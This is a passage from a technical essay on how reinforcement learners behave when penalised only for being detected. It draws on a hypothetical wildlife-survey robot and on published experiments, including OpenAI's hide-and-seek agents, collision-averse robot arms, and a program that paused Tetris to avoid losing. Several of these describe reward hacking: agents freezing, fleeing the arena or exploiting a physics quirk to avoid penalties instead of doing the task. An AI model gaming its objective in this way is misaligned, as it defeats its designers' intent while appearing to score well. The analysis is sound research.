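Starting at 0 gives untried options the highest value any option could have. In many problems this makes a greedy agent try everything, because each option turns out worse than its estimate. Here an undetected outing is worth exactly 0, so the first safe option matches its estimate and the agent stops searching.

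Q-learning stops resembling A-learning when no option is completely safe. Without the ridge and the charger, Q-learning would have three negative estimates and would return to the option whose estimate was closest to 0. Outings without punishment would keep raising the estimate for the reeds, and the robot would come to spend most of its time there. The averaging helps only once every available option has been punished.

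### What random exploration can repair

The usual guarantee that Q-learning finds the correct values requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, as *ADDQ* (2025) notes. A purely greedy robot that has settled on the ridge does not meet this condition. The standard fix is to have the agent choose a random action a small fraction of the time.

If the robot picks a place at random on one outing in ten, each of the five places gets a random visit about once in 50 outings. The robot goes back to the reeds, and with enough visits and a suitably shrinking step size, its estimate there settles at −0.02. It also learns that the animals leave it alone at the charger. Every estimate is now right, but however much the robot explores, the reeds will still rank below the ridge and the charger, and those two will stay tied.

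Random exploration also worsens the robot's results. A robot that otherwise stays on the ridge, but chooses at random one time in ten, is detected on 2.64 per cent of its outings, more often than if it went to the reeds every day. It also scores only about 4.9 on the true objective instead of 8.8. Ameloot leaves random exploration out of A-learning because it would keep exposing the agent to aversive signals.

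### The hot stove effect

Learners that avoid whatever has gone badly tend to keep underrating options that bad luck made look worse than they are, because they stop choosing those options and get no further evidence about them. When good luck makes an option look better than it is, they keep choosing it and discover the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that jumps on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

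The survey robot shows the effect if it estimates each place's value by averaging its rewards there and stops visiting a place after the first detection. If the first detection in the reeds comes on the nth visit, the final estimate is −1/n. Weighted by how likely each n is, these estimates average about −0.08, four times as bad as the true value of −0.02.

The effect can also occur when the reward is right. Suppose the robot takes nine photographs on each visit to the reeds and five on each visit to the ridge, scores a point for each photograph, loses 10 points for a detection, and already knows what the ridge is worth. If the animals notice it on its first or second visit to the reeds, its average there falls to −1 or 4, and it goes back to the ridge for good. This happens in about 4 per cent of runs. With the detection-only reward, a greedy robot that can fall back on the ridge abandons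 the reeds in every run that lasts long enough, because no number of quiet visits can make up for a single detection.

The error can appear even when the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that takes fewer samples of an option that started badly. In his example, the option's true average is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first results averaged above 0, but only once more if they did not. The expected value of the final average is −0.141, and the final average is negative 58.7 per cent of the time. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so it remains if the learner stops sampling.

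Experiments with people support the mechanism. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook had 88 students play a computer game in which some beans gave energy and others took it away. Players learned what a bean did only by eating it. They later classified 77 per cent of the harmful beans correctly, but only 61 per cent of the beneficial ones. Missing feedback is a better explanation for this gap than greater attention to losses. In a second experiment, the gap disappeared among players who were also shown what the beans they rejected would have done, whereas greater attention to losses should have produced a gap in that group as well.

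The strength of the effect in repeated gambles is less clear. Barron and Erev (2003) gave people 400 choices between a certain 3 points and a gamble that paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, and people chose it 63 per cent of the time, which suggested that the hot stove effect was weak. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, repeated the task with 42 students in Kyoto, who chose the gamble only 48 per cent of the time, and he concluded that earlier work had underrated the effect. Three of his students took the gamble exactly once in 400 choices, as one would expect if that single try had paid nothing. But two others never took it, so a bad experience with the gamble cannot explain their choices. Comparing different groups of people also gives weaker evidence than the bean experiment, which changed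 the feedback directly.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor. The survey robot faces the same trade-off. If it used the true objective and visited each place at least three times before judging it, the chance of wrongly abandoning the reeds would fall from about one in 25 to about one in 400. But the animals would notice it an average of 2.7 times during the three visits it would have to make to the clearing. Under the detection-only reward, the extra visits would disturb the animals just as often, and the robot would still end up leaving the reeds.

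## Why policy-gradient learning fades once detection is rare

Policy gradient methods keep a probability for every option and shift those probabilities a little after each batch of outings, so one unlucky detection in the reeds does not rule the reeds out, as it can for a greedy learner. But these methods learn from differences between rewards, and under the detection-only reward those differences shrink as the robot gets better at avoiding detection.

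### The push on each option

A common way to store such a policy is to give each option a score θ(a), which can be any number, and to turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b)

The sum runs over all the options b. Raising one score raises that option's probability and lowers all the others.

If r(b) is the expected reward of option b, the policy's average reward is r̄ = Σ π(b)r(b). The algorithm changes each score in proportion to the effect that a small change in it would have on r̄. Raising θ(a) by a tiny amount ε raises π(a) by επ(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) by επ(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on the average reward and dividing by ε gives

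push on a = π(a)r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b)r(b) = π(a) × [r(a) − r̄].

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) build their analysis on this formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The term in brackets is the advantage, which is the option's reward minus the policy's average reward. The algorithm multiplies the push by a step size and adds the result to the score. A score therefore moves quickly only if the robot chooses the option often and the option's reward is far from the average.

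The table gives the pushes for the survey robot under three policies.

| Option | All five at 0.2 | Reeds, ridge and charger at one third | Charger at 0.6, the rest at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clearing | −0.127 | 0 | −0.077 |
| B, stream | −0.027 | 0 | −0.027 |
| C, reeds | +0.049 | −0.0044 | +0.011 |
| D, ridge | +0.053 | +0.0022 | +0.013 |
| E, charger | +0.053 | +0.0022 | +0.079 |
| Average reward r̄ | −0.264 | −0.0067 | −0.132 |

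When all the options are equally likely, the largest update makes the agent less likely to choose the clearing. The reeds become more likely almost as fast as the ridge and the charger, because their 2 per cent chance of detection is far below the average of 26.4 per cent. Once the agent has almost stopped choosing the clearing and the stream, the largest update is about 29 times smaller, and the reeds are becoming less likely. This reversal happens when the average reward rises above −0.02, because the reeds then do worse than average.

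The true objective rises from 3.76 to 4.6 and then falls towards 2.5 as the reeds disappear, while detections decline throughout. The same pattern appeared when the robot crossed options off.

The last stage is slow. With a step size of 1, and the probabilities of choosing the clearing and the stream at zero, the average update needs about 350 repetitions to reduce the probability of choosing the reeds from one third to one tenth, and about 3,500 to reduce it to one hundredth. If the reeds were replaced by the clearing, where the chance of detection is 90 per cent, the fall from one third to one tenth would take about 8 repetitions. Mei and colleagues prove that this kind of slowdown is general. Even with exact gradients, the shortfall from the best average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and no faster.

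The slowdown partly helps this robot, since the true objective is still about 3.1 when the reeds are down to one tenth.

The gradient can fade long before the policy settles on one option, so the scores of a robot that still picks among three places at random barely move. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a bound of this type for language models. If a model's answers to a prompt earn nearly equal rewards, the gradient for that prompt is close to zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends the bound to training that also penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. For the robot, the standard deviation of the expected rewards, weighted by how often it chooses each option, falls from 0.35 at the start, when it chooses all options equally often, to 0.009 when three places remain.

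### The starting policy decides ties

In the last column of the table, the robot begins with a habit of staying at the charger. The ridge and the charger have the same reward, which doesn't depend on the photographs, and so the same advantage, 0.132. But the push multiplies the advantage by the option's current probability, so the charger's score rises six times as fast as the ridge's. If the robot had begun with a habit of going to the ridge, the ridge's score would have risen six times as fast as the charger's.

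Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the balance between two options changes over time. Under continuous updates, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two pushes. For the charger and the ridge, this rate is

[π(E) − π(D)] × (chance of detection under the current policy).

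Each step that moves the robot away from the clearing therefore widens the charger's lead over the ridge. The lead grows more slowly as detections become rare, but it never shrinks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes how, in the limit, an answer that starts out strictly more likely than every other equally correct answer ends up with all the probability. The robot that starts with probability 0.6 on the charger initially scores 1.88 on the true objective, and its score tends towards 0.

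The starting point also matters when there is a best option. Mei and colleagues simulate three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it is close to the best action within 100 updates. When the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy is drawn towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. The reward eventually corrects that bad start, but it can't correct a preference between the ridge and the charger, because both earn the same reward. Some convergence proofs don't cover such ties. *Small steps no more* (2025), for example, assumes that no two options have the same average reward, and leaves ties as an open question.

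One way to weaken the influence of the starting policy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices. Mei and colleagues show that the policy then converges to probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), whatever the starting point, where r is the reward and τ is the weight on the bonus. With τ = 0.1, the robot would spend about 35 per cent of its outings on the ridge, 35 per cent at the charger and 29 per cent in the reeds. It would be detected on about 0.8 per cent of outings and score 4.3 on the true objective. It would score only 2.5 if it divided its time between the ridge and the charger, where the animals never notice it. The score is higher with the bonus because the robot still visits the reeds.

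Sinha and colleagues propose the other change, which divides the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability. This cancels the advantage of frequent options, and a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the rewards no longer changes. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good peaks, their method covered all the peaks, while a standard method put most of its probability on one. With this change, a survey robot that earned 1 for each undetected outing would spend about 27 per cent of its time on the ridge and the same at the charger. It would also keep going to the stream, so the animals would notice it on 9.5 per cent of outings. Both changes split probability evenly among equally rewarded options instead of favouring one arbitrarily, because equal rewards give no reason to prefer any of them.

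### What a single detection does

The pushes described so far are averages over every possible outing, but a real learner works from one outing or a small batch at a time. In the simplest version, which uses the raw reward, an undetected outing scores 0 and changes nothing, so the agent learns only from outings in which it is detected.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, work out what one punishment does to a language model, which chooses its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model chose token a and the answer was wrong, then

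- the score of a changes in proportion to −π(a)(1 − π(a)), and
- the score of every other token v changes in proportion to +π(a)π(v).

Punishing a choice lowers its probability and raises the probability of the alternatives according to how likely they already were. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a strength because it lets the model fall back on what it learned before, and their models improved at mathematics when trained only on wrong answers. They also note that the updates stop once the model consistently avoids its mistakes, which protects it from overfitting. A survey robot's updates would also stop once it consistently avoided detection, but by then it might only have learned to stay at the charger.

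Each alternative's score rises in proportion to its probability, so likelier alternatives gain probability relative to less likely ones. If every alternative's score had risen by the same amount, the lost probability would have been divided in proportion, leaving their relative shares unchanged.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, proved that stronger penalties sharpen this effect. They consider one update with penalty strength β, which lowers the score of the punished option a by β(1 − π(a)) and raises the score of each other option v by βπ(v). For any two unpunished options v and u, the update multiplies the ratio of π(v) to π(u) by exp(β[π(v) − π(u)]). As β increases, the distribution over the unpunished options becomes more concentrated and moves further from its original proportions, or stays the same. The proof covers a single update from a fixed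 starting point.

Suppose the robot that chooses the charger with probability 0.6 goes to the clearing and the animals notice it. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the clearing drops from 0.1 to about 0.03, and that of the charger rises to about 0.75. The ridge's probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.075, even though the robot did not go there and the animals would not have noticed it there. With β = 2, the charger's probability reaches 0.84 and the ridge's falls to 0.05. As the second section showed, multiplying the detection penalty doesn't change how the options rank, but here it makes the robot commit faster to the option it already chose most often.

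If all the alternatives start out equally likely, learning from raw penalties never favors one unpunished alternative over another. A robot that starts with a probability of 0.2 for each location keeps the ridge and the charger equally likely in every run, because neither is ever punished and each penalty elsewhere raises both probabilities by the same amount.

### How many outings it takes to see a detection

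As the robot learns, detections become rarer, so it has less evidence to learn from. If each visit to an option has a chance p of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n visits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95 per cent, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Option | Chance of detection | Visits for a 95% chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|
| A, clearing | 0.9 | 2 |
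| B, stream | 0.4 | 6 |
| C, reeds | 0.02 | 149 |
| D, ridge | 0 | never |
| E, charger | 0 | never |

The less often the robot visits the reeds, the more outings it needs to find out how risky they are. Making 149 visits takes about 450 outings if it goes there one morning in three, and about 1,500 if it goes one morning in ten. A robot limited to a few hundred outings will usually learn to avoid the clearing and the stream, but it may never get enough evidence to tell whether the reeds or the ridge is riskier.

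### Groups in which every reward is the same

Many language models now learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the model writes a group of G answers to each prompt, and the algorithm gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all G rewards are equal, every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations set the advantages to 0 by convention, and the model learns nothing from the group. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof, and adds that if training penalizes moving away from a reference model, only that penalty still changes the model for such a group. For a robot trained this way, these groups would pull it back towards the reference policy, which is often the one it started with.

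Researchers call a group of outings zero-variance when the agent is detected on all of them or on none. If the chance of detection on each outing is q, a group of G outings has zero variance with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. For groups of eight, this is about 9 per cent when the survey robot starts with equal probabilities for all its options. When the robot divides its time equally among the reeds, the ridge and the charger, about 95 per cent of groups contain no detection. When it spends only one tenth of its time in the reeds and the rest on the ridge and at the charger, 98 per cent of groups contain none.

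Groups that contain a detection still have a strong effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that in eight outings the robot goes to the charger five times, to the ridge twice and to the reeds once, where the animals notice it. The outing to the reeds gets an advantage of −2.47, and each of the other seven gets +0.35. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, derives a formula for the total size of a group's advantages. By that formula, this group's total is about two thirds that of a group split evenly between detected and undetected outings. The advantages therefore stay fairly large, and learning fades mainly because groups with a detection become rare.

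*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the advantages in a group always add up to zero. In the softmax model, this means that an option's score changes by the step size times the sum of the advantages from outings to that option. The advantages add up to +1.77 for the five outings to the charger and +0.71 for the two to the ridge. The robot may have gone to the charger more often in this group purely by luck, but it is now more likely to go there next time.

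GRPO can therefore break a tie that raw penalties would have left in place. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, confirm this in a small simulation where three of the possible outputs are correct. Even when all outputs start equally likely, whichever correct one the early samples favour takes over. Once an option's probability is far below 1/G, a group rarely includes it and it can hardly recover. If the ridge's probability falls to 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one visit there. Across many robots that start with equal probabilities, the average true score after long training would still be about 2.5, but some robots would score near 5 and the others near 0.

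### Why resampling cannot rank the ridge above the charger

Zero-variance groups waste a lot of computation, so researchers have developed many ways to avoid or repair them. Koyluoglu measured the waste on a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems. A small untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 34.3 per cent of them wrong in all eight attempts and 17.1 per cent right in all eight. During training on randomly chosen problems, increasing the group size from four answers per problem to 32 only reduced the share of zero-variance groups from 62 to 31 per cent.

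One remedy is to discard such groups and generate more. DAPO, a widely used training method, does this until the batch is full. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, uses a variant. It draws twelve times as many prompts as it needs, generates 16 answers to each, and keeps only groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of at least 0.000001.

Other methods try to predict which prompts will give mixed results, to avoid generating answers that would be discarded. Koyluoglu sorts problems into classes by how often the untrained model solved them and keeps a running estimate of the reward variance in each class. Training improved accuracy by 5.4 points with this method and 4.1 with random selection, each at its best setting, and the method removed between 55 and 96 per cent of the zero-variance groups. DAPO reached a similar accuracy but needed about twice as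 many answers. Across ten training set-ups, however, the share of zero-variance groups removed did not correlate with the improvement in accuracy. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) recommends discarding and regenerating when every group in the batch must carry a signal and the extra computation is acceptable. It recommends a skipping rule, which takes little computation, when a prompt's recent failure to produce a mixed group reliably predicts another failure.

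These methods work for mathematics because problems differ in difficulty, so they can move computation from hopeless problems to promising ones. The survey robot has only one task, but it can discard groups without detections and keep going out until it gets a mixed one. This takes about 19 groups, or 150 outings, when it divides its time among the last three places. But every detection in those mixed groups happened in the reeds, so resampling would speed up the robot's retreat from the reeds, the best option on the true objective, and the fall from 4.6 towards 2.5 would come sooner.

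Resampling would not help the agent rank the ridge above the charger. A group drawn only from those two places always has eight rewards of 0, so resampling discards it. In the groups it keeps, an outing to the ridge and an outing to the charger get the same advantage. Koyluoglu notes that no way of choosing prompts can create a gradient on a prompt the model never solves. By the same formula, there is also no gradient on a prompt the model always solves.

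A second family of remedies keeps the zero-variance groups and changes how the algorithm computes advantages. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several, including one called RL-ZVP that builds advantages out of the model's uncertainty about each token. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses what happens when artificial failures are added to a group whose answers are all correct. With k failures added to G correct answers, each correct answer gets an advantage of

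√[k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k))],

which grows with k. With eight answers and one artificial failure it is 0.33. The analysis warns that a larger advantage does not mean better performance, and the robot shows one way this could happen. An imaginary detection added to eight undetected outings would give each real outing +0.33, wherever the robot went. If it had gone to the charger six times and to the ridge twice, the charger's score would rise three times as much. The group would no longer be silent, but all it would teach the robot is to repeat its habits.

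*Follow the Mixed Groups* observes a related risk with graded rewards, which can leave tiny reward differences in a group from which there is nothing more to learn. Suppose the microphone reports loudness, and wind on the ridge lowers the reward by 0.001 on four outings out of eight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so those four outings get advantages of about −0.94 and the other four about +0.94, the same as if the animals had noticed the robot four times. The threshold in *ReToolSQL* would let this group through.

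The reward needs a new measurement to distinguish usefully between the ridge and the charger. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) restores variance in groups of equally accurate answers by adding a second reward term for variety, so those answers can still earn different totals. For the survey robot, rewarding variety would favour alternating between the ridge and the charger, at 2.5 photographs a day, so its second term would have to depend on the photographs instead.

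## Experiments with agents that hide, run or freeze

Few published experiments penalize only detection, because designers usually want the agent to do something else too. The closest large-scale example is a game of hide-and-seek in which the only task is to stay out of sight. Other researchers combined a penalty for capture or collision with some reward for doing the task, and several of their agents stood still anyway.

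### Hide-and-seek as a detection penalty

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at the AI company OpenAI in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an area with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place. Each episode lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of the steps, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody scored during this period. At every later step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite.

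This is the detection-only reward in another form. Let Dₜ equal 1 if a seeker sees a hider at step t, and 0 otherwise. The hiders' reward at that step is 1 − 2Dₜ, so their undiscounted total over the 144 scored steps is

144 − 2 × (number of steps on which a seeker sees a hider).

Every episode has the same length, so the constant gives every policy the same 144 points and doesn't change the ranking. If the hiders could have ended or prolonged an episode, the constant would have mattered, because a longer episode would have earned more points.

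Every policy that keeps the hiders out of sight is therefore optimal, including some that the designers did not want. Baker and colleagues mention hiders that shielded themselves with boxes and ran away from the environment. To keep the game in a reasonable space, the rules give a reward of −10 to any agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square. This separate penalty removes one unwanted policy from the set that goes unpunished. A similar penalty for staying at the charger would make the ridge, which scores 5 on the true objective, the survey robot's only optimal choice, but it would not send the robot to the reeds.

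Within the square, the teams went through six strategies.

| Strategy | Team that learned it | Total episodes by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | both | early in training |
| Building forts out of boxes | hiders | about 25 million |
| Using ramps to jump into the forts | seekers | about 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | hiders | about 110 million |
| Riding on boxes to reach the fort | seekers | about 380 million |
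| Locking every unused box before building | hiders | after box riding |

The counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, the default model takes 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth strategy. Baker and colleagues had expected this strategy to be the last, but the seekers then learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box, grab the box and move it while standing on it. They could do this because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground.

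### Why the hiders kept learning

A fixed detector would probably have stopped this progression at the first good fort, because once the hiders are out of sight at every scored step, every episode earns the same reward and learning stops. When the seekers began using ramps, the old forts no longer protected the hiders from punishment. Seekers often saw hiders again, so good defences again earned more reward than poor ones under the same scoring rule.

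The animals in the survey robot's example do not get better at detecting it. A robot that divides its time between the ridge and the charger always scores 0 and stops learning. If the animals came to watch the ridge and noticed the robot on half its visits there, its overall chance of detection would rise to 0.25. About 90 per cent of groups of eight outings would then contain both detected and undetected ones, so learning would resume, but it would drive the robot to the charger, where its true score is 0. An improving opponent renews the learning signal but adds no information about the job. In hide-and-seek, the renewed signal led to elaborate building because the hiders had nothing like the charger and the boundary penalty discouraged them from leaving.

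The seekers also needed a signal to learn from, and a perfect fort would have given them none, because they would score −1 at every step whatever they tried. Varied surroundings probably helped, since some layouts would have been easier to break into than others. When Baker and colleagues reduced the randomness, fewer strategies appeared. With random walls, even teams of one with seven boxes of fixed shape went through all six stages. Without walls, teams of one to three reached four stages, and teams of one reached only two. In some of those two-stage runs, the hiders ran away, carrying boxes as movable shields. Scale also mattered, since agents trained with the two smallest batch sizes, 8,000 and 16,000, never reached ramp defence in the episodes allowed.

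Competition also makes the reward harder to interpret. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. A designer who watched only the reward would have missed the new skill. Baker and colleagues also think competition in this environment is unlikely to produce more than the six strategies.

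A designer can also raise the difficulty by hand. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, built a version of the game with flying agents in which hiders earned 0.001 for each frame out of sight. In 3.3 million steps of ordinary training, the hiders learned only to run away. When they trained through four levels of increasing difficulty, they learned to block doors and windows with movable objects. Their reward dropped sharply at the start of the second level, and then they adapted. But the design also rewarded closing an opening, so the hiders weren't trained only to stay out of sight.

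### Skills outside the game, and a job inside it

To test how general the learned skills were, Baker and colleagues retrained their agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first learned to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both at locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at counting objects that had moved out of view.

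On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents matched the final reward of the agents trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly. This is surprising, because they had spent millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills the agents had learned under the detection penalty were entangled with the original game and hard to reuse. OpenAI adds that the agents could clearly move objects precisely during hide-and-seek, but could not use that skill elsewhere after a small amount of further training.

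Baker and colleagues also put five food pellets in the middle of the area. Each pellet gave the hiders +1 per step when all the hiders were out of sight and the food was close and visible to them. In the ordinary game, hiders built forts wherever they had the best chance of staying hidden. With the food reward, they built forts around the food and ate inside. The original reward gave them no reason to prefer a fort around the food to an equally secure one elsewhere, just as the detection-only reward gives an agent no reason to prefer the ridge to the charger.

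In a harder version, a pellet vanished when a hider came close and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. To keep eating safely, the hiders needed a fort large enough to cover the whole square. They learned to build one after about 15 billion samples when the square's sides were one sixth as long as those of the game area, and after about 45 billion when they were one fifth as long. At one quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Under a reward only for avoiding detection, hiding with food and hiding without it would score equally, but here eating still earned reward. A large fort may have been too hard to discover or too hard to defend, and the experiment does not show which.

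### Running from a seeker that does not learn

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a hider against a seeker that followed a fixed script. The hider saw only through a first-person camera. The seeker chased the hider while it was in view, then went to its last known position, and then followed a list of waypoints. The game ended when the two collided, which counted as capture, or after 1,000 steps. The hider earned 0.001 for every step it survived and lost 1 on capture.

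Without discounting, a hider that survives the whole game scores 1, and one that the seeker catches after K steps scores about 0.001K − 1. The reward depends only on how long the hider avoids being caught. Like a discounted detection penalty, it favours late failure over early failure, but it does not penalise the hider for being seen. The basic hider mostly turned its back on the seeker and ran in full view. A slower hider spent more of its time out of sight with an obstacle in front of it, although it survived only about 1 per cent of its games. Neither hider had any task besides survival that it could neglect.

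Chen and colleagues then changed the hider's reward, adding 0.001 for each step on which the seeker could not see the hider and subtracting 0.001 for each step on which the seeker could. The hider now earned 0.002 for each step it was alive and unseen, and nothing for each step it was alive and in view. They also tested what the trained networks had learned, using a probe, a simple classifier that had to predict from a network's internal features whether the seeker could see the hider.

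| Hider | Term for being unseen | Games survived | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | no | 45.36% | 75.17% |
| Normal speed | yes | 18.56% | 94.92% |
| Faster | no | 34.02% | 77.92% |
| Faster | yes | 32.99% | 63.17% |

At normal speed, the hider with the extra term carried much clearer information about its own visibility but survived less than half as often. This may not be enough to conclude that rewarding concealment teaches an agent to recognise when it is visible without teaching it how to survive.

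The study is too small to support that. Chen and colleagues describe 100 test games per hider, but the survival rates match counts out of 97. At normal speed, the hiders survived 44 and 18 games, a difference too large to attribute to chance in the test games. But those games tested only one reported policy of each kind, so they do not show how much results would vary between training runs. Among the faster hiders, survival differed by a single game and the difference in probe results was reversed. A hider also developed clear internal information without the extra term, reaching 94.58 per cent on the probe when it trained against a seeker that wandered at random.

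The extra term also doubled the most a hider could earn in a game, from 1 to 2, while the penalty for capture stayed at 1. Even if the drop in survival is real, it might come from this relatively weaker penalty and not from the attention to visibility.

### Robots that avoid collisions by avoiding the task

A robot arm can avoid collisions by keeping still, just as the survey robot can avoid detection by staying at its charger. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) tested how a simulated arm with two joints responded to collision penalties of different sizes. The arm had to touch a target without hitting an obstacle. At each step it lost points in proportion to its distance from the target and gained 2 points if it was within 3 centimetres. Each episode lasted 200 steps unless a collision ended it. The researchers trained the arm for 15,000 episodes with each of four penalties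 and averaged the results over three runs.

With a penalty of −20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle; it moved quickly toward the target and sometimes hit the obstacle on the way. With −1,000, it collided less often but stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Penalties of −100 and −200 gave similar total rewards, but −200 led to half as many collisions as −100.

Rough arithmetic explains the pattern. An arm that spent all 200 steps at the target would earn 400. For simplicity, we can ignore the points lost for distance and assume that an attempt either earns 400 or ends in a collision before earning anything. An attempt then beats a score of 0 on average if the chance of collision is below 95 per cent with a penalty of −20, 67 per cent with −200 and 29 per cent with −1,000. An untrained arm may easily collide more than 29 per cent of the time. With the −1,000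 penalty, it would then do better by staying still, which gives it no practice at avoiding the obstacle.

The result resembles the do-nothing policy but has a different cause. When the reward is only a penalty for detection, the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are best. The arm's reward also included two terms for the task, so the size of its penalty determined how much those terms counted. A reliable, collision-free reach would still have scored higher than freezing at every penalty Pham and colleagues tried. The arm froze because it had not learned such a reach, and the heavy penalty meant it would lose a lot of reward while learning one.

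The penalty's size affects the survey robot less once photographs count towards its reward, because the ridge is both safe and useful. Even without the ridge, staying at the charger would be best only if the penalty for one detection exceeded the reward for 450 photographs.

A later experiment shows more directly that a frozen robot may have a learning problem. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, trained a simulated arm to press a button in a box. The arm earned a small reward for approaching the button and a larger one for pressing it, and lost points for hitting the rest of the box. The researchers wanted several policies that pressed the button in different ways, and used an existing method, Domino, for comparison. When they greatly increased the collision penalty, Domino produced policies that never touched the button or the box and earned returns close to zero.

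The paper's own method did better under the same penalty. It first searched over whole arm movements, without a policy, and kept good and varied ones. It then trained the policies partly on recordings of these movements. Returns still fell when the penalty rose, but every policy pressed the button. Pressing was therefore worthwhile under the written reward, and the policies trained with Domino had failed to find that behavior.

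Freezing also occurred without an exaggerated penalty. Braun and colleagues used the ordinary penalty and added random noise to the policy's parameters to encourage exploration. The arm hit the box so often that its final policies tended to leave the button alone. Something similar may happen whenever exploration brings many penalties before any success.

Starting with recordings of successful trips to the reeds would help the survey robot less, because the detection-only reward would still push it away from the reeds after each detection. The recordings helped Braun and colleagues because they rewarded the arm for pressing the button once it had learned how.

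### Waiting until the last moment

An agent may also postpone a penalty that it cannot avoid. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to reach a point 1 to 5 metres away within six seconds. The robot earned its task reward only in the last second, based on how close it was to the target. Throughout the episode it lost points for collisions, high torques and abrupt changes of action, among other things, and it lost more when it was walking.

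The robot learned to stand still until the last moment and then run, because discounting made the penalties for walking count for less the later they came. Waiting did not delay the task reward, which came at a fixed time.

A discounted detection-only reward creates the same preference for late penalties. But Rudin and colleagues also rewarded the robot for reaching its target, so it did run in the end. With only the penalties, it would have gained nothing by moving. They changed the behaviour by subtracting a point whenever the robot moved at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target. Like OpenAI's boundary penalty, this penalised one unwanted way of keeping the other penalties low.

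### The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013; not the Murphy who wrote *Reinforcement Learning*) is a humorous paper about a working program that plays several old Nintendo games with a single method. In a well-known example, the program paused Tetris just before it was about to lose. It had no penalty for losing and did not use reinforcement learning, although the pause looks like a pure case of avoiding a penalty.

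Murphy recorded a person playing each game briefly and looked for places in the console's memory where the numbers tended to go up. These might hold the score, the level or the player's position. The program then simulated possible sequences of button presses and favored those that increased these numbers. In *Super Mario Bros.* it jumped into a pit, probably because the objective did not include lives and dying only moved Mario back a little.

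The program played Tetris terribly. It completed no lines, perhaps because placing a piece earned a few points at once, which rewarded dropping pieces quickly over fitting them together. Just before the game would have ended, it paused and never resumed. It also paused in *Bubble Bobble*, for about a thousand frames, until its search happened to find a promising sequence. It then resumed and killed three monsters. Some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising during that pause, so Murphy thinks the program probably counted pausing as modest progress.

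Pausing in Tetris is still a do-nothing policy, and the program probably chose it because every way of continuing looked worse. Those are its only similarities to behavior under a detection-only reward. The survey robot stays at its charger because it receives no penalty there, whereas Murphy's program was probably collecting small amounts of spurious progress.

### Stealth with the task removed

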